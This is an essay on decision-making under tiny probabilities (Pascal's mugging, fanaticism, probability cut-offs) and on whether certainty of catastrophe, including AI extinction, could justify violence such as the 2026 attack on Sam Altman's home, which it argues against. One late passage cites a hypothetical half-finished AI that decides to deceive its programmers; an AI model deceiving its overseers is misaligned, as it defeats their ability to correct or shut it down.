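Suppose the biologists studying the microbe discover a worse danger and agree that it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. That comes to 8,000 expected deaths. If the government values a life at $10 million, as the landlord did, avoiding this danger is worth $80 billion. Keeping the microbe in tanks means giving up only $30 billion, so the government should use the tanks.

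If the release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each person's risk of dying is the same as if it were certain to fatally poison 8,000 people chosen at random from the world's population. An official might feel that the first risk is as good as zero, but he would not say that of the second. If the chance of killing everyone rose to 1.1 in a million, every person alive would be safer with the certain poisonings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar argument about benefits, in which everybody prefers a small chance of helping all of them to the certainty of helping one.

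That seems a good reason to count the one-in-a-million danger in full. It is less clear that we should still multiply the probability by the stakes when the probability is a trillion times smaller and the stakes are a trillion times greater.

### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun, so he offers Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which contains 10 livres, the mugger will pay him back many times over tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man keeps his promises, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is much less likely to pay him 20,000 livres than 100.

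This sensible answer works as long as Pascal's credence falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows. The mugger then says he has magical powers and can give Pascal any number of extra happy days. Pascal's credence that the mugger has these powers and will use them as promised is 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal expects to gain 100 happy days and lose one, so he hands over his wallet.

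The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007. In his version, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless his victim gives him five dollars.

Pascal could escape the mugger's argument if his credence in a promise of *N* days were always below 1/*N*. But it is hard to see why his credence should keep falling in proportion to the offer, when the mugger can multiply the offer by a trillion in a few words. A better reply is that refusing might be just as likely to bring an enormous reward, perhaps from a rival magician who admires people who stand up to muggers. The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* similarly objects to the real Pascal's argument for believing in God that some other god might punish believers.

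This reply is weaker when there is evidence that one choice is better. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future instead of magic. Pascal may also be wrong about his own expected utilities, and in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises him to allow for such mistakes.

Pascal's reasoning leads to fanaticism, the view that any tiny probability of a sufficiently enormous outcome can outweigh a certain moderate one. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* so large that an ε chance of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) extends the view to disasters, so that however bad a certain harm is, a tiny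 chance of some even greater disaster is worse.

Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good or bad outcomes can be is a fanatic. They will prefer a probability ε of an outcome worth *V* to a certain outcome worth *v* whenever *V* is more than *v*/ε, and without a limit *V* can always be that large. Wilkinson gives the example of a donor with $2,000, who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or pay for research that might let blissful minds run on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. If enough lives depend on the research, a fanatic will pay for it even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

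But a person can worry about the microbe without being a fanatic. They can count a one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths in full without doing the same for every smaller chance of a larger death toll.

### Fifty thousand good trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how a series of reasonable choices can turn someone into a fanatic. In its example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 0.999 probability of ten years. You accept, and he then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by only 0.1%.

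| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10<sup>100</sup> | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

After 50,000 trades, you die that night. Wilkinson gives a version about saving strangers' lives, and points out that the argument does not assume expected value theory and rests on only two premises. The first is that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for some slight reduction in its probability. The second is transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

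The same argument works for disasters. A 99.9% chance of 10,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 certain deaths, a 99.8% chance of 100,000 deaths is worse still, and so on. If the series never ends, some tiny chance of an unimaginable disaster is worse than 1,000 certain deaths. However, if we count only people now alive, the series stops after six steps, at a 99.4% chance of a billion deaths. To reach a fanatical conclusion, we have to count vast numbers of people who might live in the future or elsewhere in the universe.

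You can respond to the devil by accepting all the trades, by refusing one of them, or by denying transitivity. Accepting them all is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. It almost certainly kills you tonight, and it also causes problems in the St. Petersburg game, where you toss a coin until it lands heads and win $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Three quarters of games pay $4 or less, but each of the infinitely many possible prizes adds $1 to the expected value. If every extra dollar is worth as much as the last, the game is worth more than any prize it can pay. You should then be disappointed to win a million dollars, and be willing to swap it for another game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people with such preferences will sometimes pay to avoid information.

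Wilkinson thinks our horror at fanaticism is poor evidence against it, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is a good reason to distrust someone who feels that the microbe is safe, but a weaker reason to distrust someone who refuses a gamble with odds of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. We can show that ignoring 1% risks is a mistake by watching what happens to people who do it, but we can't test odds of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> that way.

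The philosopher Bradley Monton similarly objects that we do not live long enough for such gambles to average out. Wilkinson replies that moral choices affect the whole world, and that if everyone gambles often enough, the gambles will eventually pay off. That reply works for chances of one in a million, but if eight billion people each took a million gambles at 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, the chance that even one of them would win would still be below 1 in 10<sup>84</sup>. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many people making such choices, but that is a lot to assume when deciding whether to gamble or help a child with malaria.

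He also argues that a preference between two gambles should not change when all the stakes are multiplied by the same number, and that rejecting this principle to avoid fanaticism has serious drawbacks. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) reply in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* that attitudes to risk can reasonably depend on the stakes. Many people would toss a coin for a chance to turn $10 into $25, but would not bet their homes on the same terms.

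### Refusing a trade

Beckstead and Thomas use "timidity" to mean refusing one of the devil's trades no matter how many years he offers. They argue that timidity is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid theory implies that a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number would be no better. Engineers then improve the machine so that, when it works, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. A second improvement raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. Each change is obviously worth making. But after a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a stupendous number of people and otherwise saves nobody, so the timid theory implies that the engineers have achieved nothing.

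The usual explanation for timidity is that value has an upper limit, a lower limit or both. If there is an upper limit, the mugger's offer should be refused, because a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of even the best reward he could give would not be worth what he asks for. Monton doubts that limits on value deal with every case. He imagines someone with 1,000 days to live who can give up 999 of them to play a St. Petersburg game for days of life, with at most 999 tosses. The expected winnings are 999 days, but she has a seven-in-eight chance of having fewer than ten days left.

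A limit on how bad an outcome can be is especially awkward for disasters. Suppose the badness of *n* deaths is *n*/(*n* + 1 billion), which can never reach 1. A trillion certain deaths then have a badness of about 0.999. A gamble with a 0.2% chance of saving everybody and a 99.8% chance of killing 10<sup>100</sup> people has a badness of about 0.998, so the gamble counts as the better choice. A limit can also make our choices depend on people we cannot affect. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if wonderful events in remote galaxies long ago had already brought the world near its maximum value, greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty would hardly matter.

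A person who denies transitivity can approve of every trade and still say that the first ticket is better than the last. But if she acts on each preference, the devil can charge her a dollar for each of the 50,000 trades and another dollar to return the first ticket, which leaves her with the ticket she started with and $50,001 less.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, suggests that rationality may require neither fanaticism nor its opposite. Someone could have no settled preference between a sure good and a tiny chance of an enormous one, and could rationally choose either. This view is attractive because it would allow Wilkinson's donor to prevent the death from malaria without being irrational. But it gives no guidance to a donor who wants to know which choice is better.

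### Ignoring the improbable

Many people would rather ignore very small probabilities. Monton defends this and calls it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed in 1714 that we treat such probabilities as zero.

Suppose the government ignores anything less probable than 1 in 100 million. The microbe has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which is above this cut-off, so the government counts it in full. A biologist then points out that the microbe could become deadly through any of a thousand different mutations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance. Each scenario is below the cut-off, so the government now ignores all 8,000 expected deaths, even though the biologist has only described the same danger in more detail.

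Barrington (2022) gives a similar example in *Deontological decision theory*. Boris and Doris each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and both ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 people in it, so he is not allowed to fire. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, containing 99 and 101 people. Each building has only a 0.2% chance of being hit, so she ignores both possibilities and is allowed to fire.

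A defender can reply, as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* does, that we should add similar possibilities together before applying the cut-off. Beckstead and Thomas describe a neater version, tail discounting, which ranks an option's outcomes from best to worst and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. The thousand mutations all fall at the bad end, where together they are too probable to ignore. But the cut-off still matters far too much. A 1 in 100 million chance of killing everyone counts as 80 expected deaths, while a 1 in 101 million chance, which would otherwise come to about 79, counts only as a tie-breaker.

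Barrington's other objections concern differences between risks below the cut-off. A doctor who ignores risks below 1 in 500,000 has a vaccine with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing her patient. She adds a chemical that turns it bright pink and makes it a hundred times deadlier. Both risks are below the cut-off, so she has no reason to prefer the original vaccine. She could use the ignored risk to break the tie, but if the pink vaccine made her patient's arm slightly less sore, there would be no tie and she would have to choose the pink one.

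Ignoring small probabilities also means ignoring the size of the harm. Barrington imagines a car with a device that will set off all the world's nuclear weapons if the driver hits somebody. A driver who ignores the small chance of hitting anyone will be as willing to drive this car as an ordinary one. If that chance is one in a million, she is ignoring the same 8,000 expected deaths as the official who dismissed the microbe. She will also refuse excellent bets, such as risking a penny for a 1 in 365 chance of winning a billion dollars, if she treats that chance as zero.

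Someone could avoid most of these results by lowering the cut-off to one in a quadrillion. That would still exclude Bostrom's mugger, whose chance of keeping his promise is one in ten quadrillion. But she would then have to count one-in-a-million catastrophes in full, just as someone who maximises expected value does, so she couldn't use the cut-off to dismiss the microbe.

Ignored risks also add up, as they did for the ambulance service. Suppose a million companies each want to run an experiment with an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and each ignores risks below 1 in 100,000. The chance of at least one disaster is

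1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* answers this sort of objection by judging policies instead of single acts. A driver might ignore the danger of one journey without a seatbelt, but not a 1 in 100 chance of dying over a lifetime of such journeys. This is good advice for someone who will make all the journeys herself. The companies are a harder case, because each runs only one experiment and can truthfully say that the risk from its policy is below the cut-off. A regulator could add all the experiments together, but he would then forbid an experiment if there were a million others and permit the same one if there were only five. If he counts expected deaths, he can object to the first company's 8,000 without knowing how many others will apply.

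### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that the expected loss from climate change might have no upper limit. His argument depends on how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as the disaster gets worse. Suppose that losing half the world's income is one unit of harm, and that each further halving doubles the harm. The expected loss is finite if each halving is a quarter as likely as the one before, but if each is half as likely, every step adds the same amount to the expected loss, which then grows without limit.

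When probabilities fall this slowly, the distribution has a fat tail. Weitzman thought the tail was fat because scientists have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. Even if the true distribution is a thin-tailed bell curve, they do not know how wide it is, and allowing for this makes extreme outcomes much more probable. He combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that the harm from a given loss of income grows without limit as people approach having nothing. He called the result the dismal theorem.

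In Weitzman's analysis, the expected loss from climate change becomes finite if we assume a limit on how bad things can get, but its size may then depend almost entirely on where we put the limit. He therefore thought economists should be much less confident in cost-benefit analyses that concentrate on moderate warming. He did not conclude that we should spend everything we have on preventing climate change.

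William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, namely a sufficiently fat tail and a sufficiently strong aversion to losing almost everything. He pointed out that such an aversion would require us to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit us, even if it were 1 in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Also, if warming turns out to be at the dangerous end of the range, governments may learn this early enough to cut emissions before the worst happens.

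The asteroid example is a good objection to assuming unlimited losses, and it is much the same as the objection to fanaticism. The point about learning is less reassuring because it depends on a timely warning, as the health minister's decision about the flu vaccine did. Even a limited loss can be worth spending a great deal of money to prevent. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths.

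Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, raises a similar problem about the far future. He argues that our evidence may support a probability distribution so spread out that the future has no defined expected value. By expected value theory alone, nothing we can do would then be better than anything else. Someone deciding about the microbe can avoid this problem if she is willing to set the far future aside and compare only the effects on people now alive.

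### Is worrying about AI like paying the mugger?

Critics of people who worry that AI will cause human extinction often compare them to Pascal. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, a blog post by one such critic, objects to assuming that an unprecedented catastrophe must have at least a 1% chance of happening. It argues that probabilities in large systems are often extremely close to 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and with 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion.

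Being able to imagine a disaster doesn't justify giving it a 1% probability. But the chance of 40 coins all landing heads is tiny only because the tosses are independent. If someone glued the coins to a board, all facing the same way, they would all land heads half the time. To apply the example to AI, the critic has to show that extinction would require many independent pieces of bad luck. And if the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, we need evidence about AI to tell which.

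*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives the usual defence of concern about AI against the charge that it relies on tiny probabilities. Its author asked people who work on AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade, and they gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%. Nobody said that the chance was 1 in a sextillion (10<sup>21</sup>) but that the stakes made up for it. The author's own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of people with red hair. These are ordinary probabilities, and someone who accepts one of them can argue for precautions without claiming that enormous stakes outweigh a tiny chance.

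These estimates may still be wrong. The author admits that people who expect extinction are more likely to take jobs trying to prevent it, so surveying people in those jobs will produce high numbers. But a critic who thinks 10% is a bad estimate should explain what is wrong with it. Calling it Pascalian suggests it would be too small to matter even if it were correct.

A commenter on the post, who works in AI safety, makes the better objection that one person can hardly affect the danger, even if it is large. Tarsney replies to this kind of worry by distinguishing a small probability from a small change in a larger one. A voter slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. Similarly, someone who reduces the risk of extinction from, say, 10% to 9.999% slightly raises an already substantial chance of survival. A rule to ignore improbable outcomes does not apply, because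 neither extinction nor survival is improbable.

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, considers whether people who ignore tiny probabilities can dismiss such work. According to an online *Summary* of her paper, it is not clear that they can, because people acting together can have an effect too large to ignore. In one example, spending $1 billion on AI safety reduces the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. If every dollar contributes equally, a $4,000 donation reduces it by only 1 in 25 billion. A donor who ignores probabilities below one in a billion will keep her money, and if all 250,000 donors needed to fund the programme do the same, nobody will pay for it.

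Once the effect is counted, it still has to be compared with what else the money could do. A 1 in 100,000 reduction saves 80,000 of the people now alive in expectation. At Wilkinson's illustrative price of $2,000 a life, the same billion dollars would save 500,000 people from malaria. Someone who counts only present people should therefore give to the malaria charity, unless she thinks the AI programme would reduce the risk by at least six times as much as assumed here. If she also cares about future generations, the comparison may favour the AI programme.

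The table shows what follows for people who estimate the danger at much less than 10%. It includes only the eight billion people now alive, at $10 million per life.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Value of removing the danger entirely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | $8,000 trillion |
| 1% | 80 million | $800 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $80 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | $80,000 |
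| 1 in a sextillion | 0.000000000008 | less than a cent |

The first two amounts are more than the world earns in a year, so nobody could pay them, but they show that many precautions would be worthwhile at either probability. Someone whose estimate is one in a million should still support a measure that costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the danger, since that reduction is worth $8 billion. She should oppose one that costs $100 billion, even if it would remove the danger completely.

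If the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion, almost no measure is worth its cost, even when we count the danger in full. Someone who disagrees would have to appeal to people who do not exist yet. Tarsney quotes Bostrom's estimate that a future civilisation spread among the stars could support at least 10<sup>52</sup> human lives in digital form. With that many lives at stake, even a 1 in a sextillion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10<sup>31</sup> lives. It is fair to compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* also rejects it, partly because at such odds nobody can tell whether an action makes the future better or worse.

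But it takes a great deal of evidence to justify an estimate of one in a trillion. If she allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that she has misunderstood AI and that the real danger is 1%, her overall estimate should be at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the risk from the microbe.

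## Should someone who feels certain of catastrophe break ordinary moral rules?

Martin, a retired builder, feels certain that the new dam above his town will burst, so he doesn't have to worry about tiny probabilities. He says 10,000 people will die when the company fills the reservoir this spring. The company's director has ignored all his letters. A neighbour remarks that Martin could kill the director. Martin is horrified, and the neighbour concludes that he can't really believe his prediction, since anyone who did would readily accept one death to save a town.

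This consistency challenge has some force. Martin probably accepts that the authorities may torture the bomber in Paris, and 10,000 lives is well above the illustrative threshold of 1,000. An absolutist about killing could refuse without awkwardness, but Martin, like most people, isn't an absolutist.

Whether the dam is sound depends on its concrete, not on what Martin might do about it, so critics who argue that a belief must be false if it would justify murder are mistaken. Some make the weaker claim that nobody should be allowed to spread such a belief. That is a worry about free speech, and a town that silenced everyone with alarming views about dams would eventually silence someone worth listening to.

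### What the neighbour assumes

The neighbour's argument needs four premises.

1. The dam will burst unless somebody stops the company.
2. Killing the director would stop it.
3. Nothing less terrible would work as well.
4. The killing would have no side effects bad enough to outweigh the benefit.

Martin is certain only of the first. The neighbour added the other three, and they are the kind of helpful feature that Shue calls idealization.

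Suppose Martin's campaign for an independent inspection has a 30% chance of stopping the company. If he kills the director, there is a 5% chance that the company gives up in shock. Otherwise her deputy takes over, and because nobody wants to side with a murderer, the chance of an inspection stopping the company drops to 10%. Killing her therefore gives a 5% + (95% × 10%), or 14.5%, chance of stopping the company. The table shows the expected deaths, including the director's.

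| Chance that the dam bursts if filled | Expected deaths if Martin campaigns | Expected deaths if he kills the director |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 856 |
| 50% | 3,500 | 4,276 |
| 90% | 6,300 | 7,696 |
| 100% | 7,000 | 8,551 |

Martin's reason not to kill the director gets stronger as he becomes more certain about the dam. In the ticking bomb calculation, torture that failed left the city no worse off, so a big enough bomb could always justify the torture. In Martin's case, a failed killing makes the disaster more likely, and the expected harm this adds grows with the number of people in the valley.

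It also doesn't help the neighbour to say that a man facing certain doom should try anything. Killing the director can't prevent a disaster that will happen whatever anybody does. If people can still prevent the disaster, Martin has to ask whether the killing would hinder them.

*Sarah Connor and Existential Risk* (2011), an online discussion named after the heroine of the *Terminator* films, began with someone asking what to do if another person was about to build a dangerous AI. This alarmed other members so much that the writer deleted most of the question. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about risks from AI, argued in a comment quoted there that in any realistic situation, a criminal who attacked AI researchers would almost certainly worsen humanity's prospects in return for an unlikely and limited gain. He thought the hypothetical cases mislead us because in them we suppose that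 an act with bad consequences has good ones.

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists many of these consequences. Researchers would move to better-guarded companies. Frightened executives would probably hurry, and would have an excuse to cancel outside audits and treat employees who have doubts as security threats. Politicians would avoid meeting people who worry about AI, and China's government, which does not tolerate violence by private groups, would stop discussing an international agreement with them.

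The essay offers little evidence for these predictions. One reader replied that radical environmentalists have not done much damage to the ordinary environmental movement. Another pointed out that people who favour violence are unlikely to join the debate, so weak points in the case against it may go uncorrected. That is a fair warning about the details, but the neighbour's argument depends on all four of his premises, so a critic only has to make one of them doubtful.

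If he wants to know whether Martin believes his own predictions, he could find out whether Martin still lives below the dam.

### Why feeling certain proves little

So far we have not questioned Martin's certainty about the dam. He might also become certain that killing the director would save the town, and then, by his own calculation, he should do it.

Suppose that in a population of a million, ten people could prevent a catastrophe by killing somebody, and all ten feel certain of it. Suppose also that one in a thousand of the others feels just as certain but is wrong. About 1,000 people are then mistaken, so someone who feels certain has only about a 1% chance of being right. These numbers are invented, but a participant in the Sarah Connor discussion made a similar claim about history. He said that countless people have thought they had to kill some nonviolent person to save the world,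 and that he knew of no evidence that any of them had been right.

Martin could answer that a 1% chance of saving 10,000 people is still worth 100 lives. This holds only if mistaken killings do little harm. If each leads to 100 deaths on average, the thousand people who are mistaken do as much harm as the ten who are right do good. The man who shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 helped to start a war that killed millions, although the great powers had already been preparing for one.

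In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people go wrong in this direction because they evolved to believe sincerely that they should seize power for the good of the tribe. Ancestors who believed this and succeeded, he says, went on to benefit themselves. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". The evolutionary story is speculative, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. Anger at being ignored, or a wish to be the hero, could distort Martin's judgment just as badly, and he would notice only that killing the director seemed right.

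Yudkowsky's remedy, in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), is a rule against doing certain things even when they seem right. A risk threshold sets how much doubt is too much, but Martin has to estimate that doubt himself. An ethical injunction is for people whose estimate may also be wrong. Yudkowsky gives two grounds for having one. We may know that people who reach a given conclusion, such as "I should rob a bank for the greater good", are usually fooling themselves. Or we may know from history that a type of act occasionally goes disastrously wrong for reasons that nobody included in the calculation.

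One objection is that Martin could account for these reasons by lowering his estimate to allow for bias and unexpected harms, then kill the director if the calculation still favoured it. Yudkowsky replies that the second calculation may be corrupted too. He imagines a half-finished AI that concludes it should deceive its programmers. They would want it to shut down automatically, without working out whether shutting down was a good idea, because the fault that led it to favour deception would probably affect that decision as well.

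Yudkowsky also notices that people who decide they are cleverer than their ethics nearly always argue for being less strict. If they were correcting honest errors, one would expect some of them to find they had been too lenient.

### Hare's two levels

Philosophers had discussed similar ideas long before. A reader of *Ends Don't Justify Means* mentioned R. M. Hare, a British utilitarian who distinguished two levels of moral thinking in his book *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned, such as "don't kill" and "keep your promises", and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they work out which act, or which set of principles, would be best for everyone.

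Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no selfishness, who could think critically about every choice and so would need no principles. Human beings are short of time and information and easily deceive themselves, so they do better to use critical thinking mainly to choose their principles, preferably when calm, and to rely on those principles the rest of the time. On this view, Martin's horror at the neighbour's suggestion comes from a good moral education, not from a failure to think the matter through, and a utilitarian has reason to be glad of it.

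Yudkowsky's position is close to Hare's. He thinks a well-designed AI might rightly sacrifice one person to save five, though he would not trust himself to do it. They differ mainly on emergencies. Hare allowed people to turn to critical thinking when their principles conflict or their situation is very unusual, and a coming catastrophe seems to meet both conditions. Yudkowsky warns people never to wait until they are tempted before deciding whether they are wiser than their ethics. He seems right about this, at least when it comes to killing, because almost everyone who contemplates murder for the greater good believes their situation is very unusual.

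### When only one person has to be wrong

A group may still be unreliable even if each person in it is quite reliable. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases where any one member of a group can act for everybody, whatever the rest think. If the act is harmful, one person who overestimates its value is enough to cause the harm. The paper gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a couple of dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

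Suppose a drastic act would be a mistake, and each of *N* people has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be justified. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If *p* is 5%, the chance rises quickly with the size of the group.

| People who could act | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

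Even if nobody in the group is selfish or biased and their average opinion is very accurate, what they do depends on whoever has the most extreme opinion. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner often pays too much because the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the prize's value.

The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. If ten friends get all their information about the dam from Martin, they may all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that anybody acts is then closer to 5% than to 40%. This lower chance shouldn't reassure Martin, though, because friends who only repeat his opinions can't correct them.

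Someone who feels certain of catastrophe can learn more from people who have thought about the question for themselves. Suppose he begins by thinking that killing the director is as likely to be justified as not, and that he and two others each judge such questions correctly 95% of the time. He judges that it is justified, and they both disagree. One disagreement cancels out his own judgment, and the other leaves him with a 5% chance of being right, so he would have to ignore them to remain certain.

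Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the curse. People can share their evidence. They can also estimate the act's likely value given that nobody else favours it, as a sensible bidder lowers her bid in case she has overestimated. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related point that the curse does not afflict all agents as such. People who cannot make such estimates reliably can leave the decision to a vote or to the law, a policy Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". Under this policy, Martin may still believe that everyone else is wrong about the dam, but he would abide by the vote or the law.

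The best objection is that people who did not comply have done a great deal of good. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the war in Vietnam was going. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* claims that such people do more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public as well as officials with security clearance. They also accept that a little unilateralism may help if people are usually too deferential.

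These replies are inconclusive, but Ellsberg's example would be a poor guide for Martin anyway. Ellsberg gave people information and let them decide what to do about it, whereas killing the director would prevent her from answering Martin at all.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard (Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, Associated Press, 2026). According to the federal complaint, he had written about planning to kill Altman and about humanity's "impending extinction" by AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His lawyers said that he had been having an acute mental health crisis and that the case was "a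 property crime at best" (*Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). In July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (*Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

If the defence is right about his state of mind, the case provides little evidence about what a belief in catastrophe leads people who reason carefully to do. But it revived the consistency challenge, and Yudkowsky was an obvious target because he has argued for years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

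Yudkowsky condemned the attack within days in a long essay. He mainly argued that violence by individuals could not prevent extinction. He said a ban on building superhuman AI has to work everywhere, because a system built in Iceland would be just as deadly to people in San Francisco. If one executive stopped work, his company would replace him, and if one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips it would have used. Preventing one coal-fired power station makes the world very slightly cooler, but in his view shutting down 5% of AI research only delays everybody's death by a short time. He compared violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however sure the parents are of the diagnosis.

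The comparison is unfair to the people Yudkowsky wants to persuade. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while the head of an AI company has some influence over AI. Yudkowsky also claims more than he needs to. An attack might delay one company a little and still be a terrible idea, because it would make an international agreement less likely.

His example from the 1940s is better. Many people then feared that every country would get nuclear weapons and that somebody would eventually use them. They spent years building a system of treaties and inspections rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove they were sincere. That system has slowed the spread of the weapons far more than pessimists expected.

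Yudkowsky wants a treaty that governments would enforce, if diplomacy failed, by destroying an illegal data centre with conventional weapons. He says this differs from a firebombing because lawful force is predictable and avoidable. A government that knows the rule can avoid harm by following it, but nobody can find out what rules a stranger with a firebomb is applying.

That difference is important, and it also means that many people have to agree before anyone uses force. But governments still have to answer the same questions as Martin. They could be wrong about the danger, and an airstrike on a nuclear power could start the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Public rules make such mistakes easier to catch beforehand, if governments listen to the people who point them out.

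### Is violence wrong only because it fails?

Someone who is told only that violence will not work may look for a more effective kind. The argument that violence is ineffective also seems to miss what is wrong with murder. If killing the director would raise the chance of stopping the company from 30% to 31%, and the dam is 90% likely to burst when filled, the killing would save 90 lives in expectation and take one. The argument then gives no reason against the killing.

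Yudkowsky says that he relies on this argument because it should convince people whatever their morals. That is reasonable. If a man is about to burn down a rival's barn and has stopped listening to anything else, his sister may tell him that it won't end the feud. She hasn't conceded that arson would be fine if it did. But she should also tell him that it would be wrong even then, in case he thinks of a way to make it work.

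His earlier essays give another reason. People who let themselves murder for the greater good tend to do it when they shouldn't, so they should never let themselves do it. He says openly that he doesn't think the ordinary prohibitions are right apart from their consequences. His argument explains why Martin shouldn't trust his estimate of 31%, but it is a rather thin account of why murder is wrong, because it considers only the unreliability of murderers and leaves out the director.

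Someone who accepts a moral constraint against killing can say that Martin would wrong *her* by killing her. She may be right about the dam, and an honest mistake would hardly make her liable to be killed as McMahan's captive is liable to torture. Saving ninety lives in expectation also wouldn't justify the killing for someone whose threshold for overriding the constraint is 1,000 lives.

But a catastrophe could be large enough to pass any threshold, and then the constraint would no longer protect her. Martin's reason to doubt that he has understood the situation would still protect her. People who expect a catastrophe therefore need both arguments.

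### What about someone who really is certain?

The Sarah Connor discussion quotes Yudkowsky's line "Bad argument gets counterargument. Does not get bullet. Never." One participant objected that following this rule could get everybody killed if the world were really at stake. He imagined a popular speaker in a slave-owning country who was winning support for killing slaves who could no longer work. Anyone who argued with the speaker would be punished as a warning to others, so the participant concluded that it would be right to assassinate the speaker.

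In *Ends Don't Justify Means*, Yudkowsky calls one reply to such cases a dodge. The reply is that a person who knows his mind is unreliable can't be in the situation described, because no human can have the required certainty that a murder will save five lives. Yudkowsky objects that people do face terrible choices, and that having any legal system that punishes the guilty means accepting that some innocent people will be jailed. In *Ethical Injunctions*, he says he doesn't know whether he can endorse rules that hold in every possible state of knowledge.

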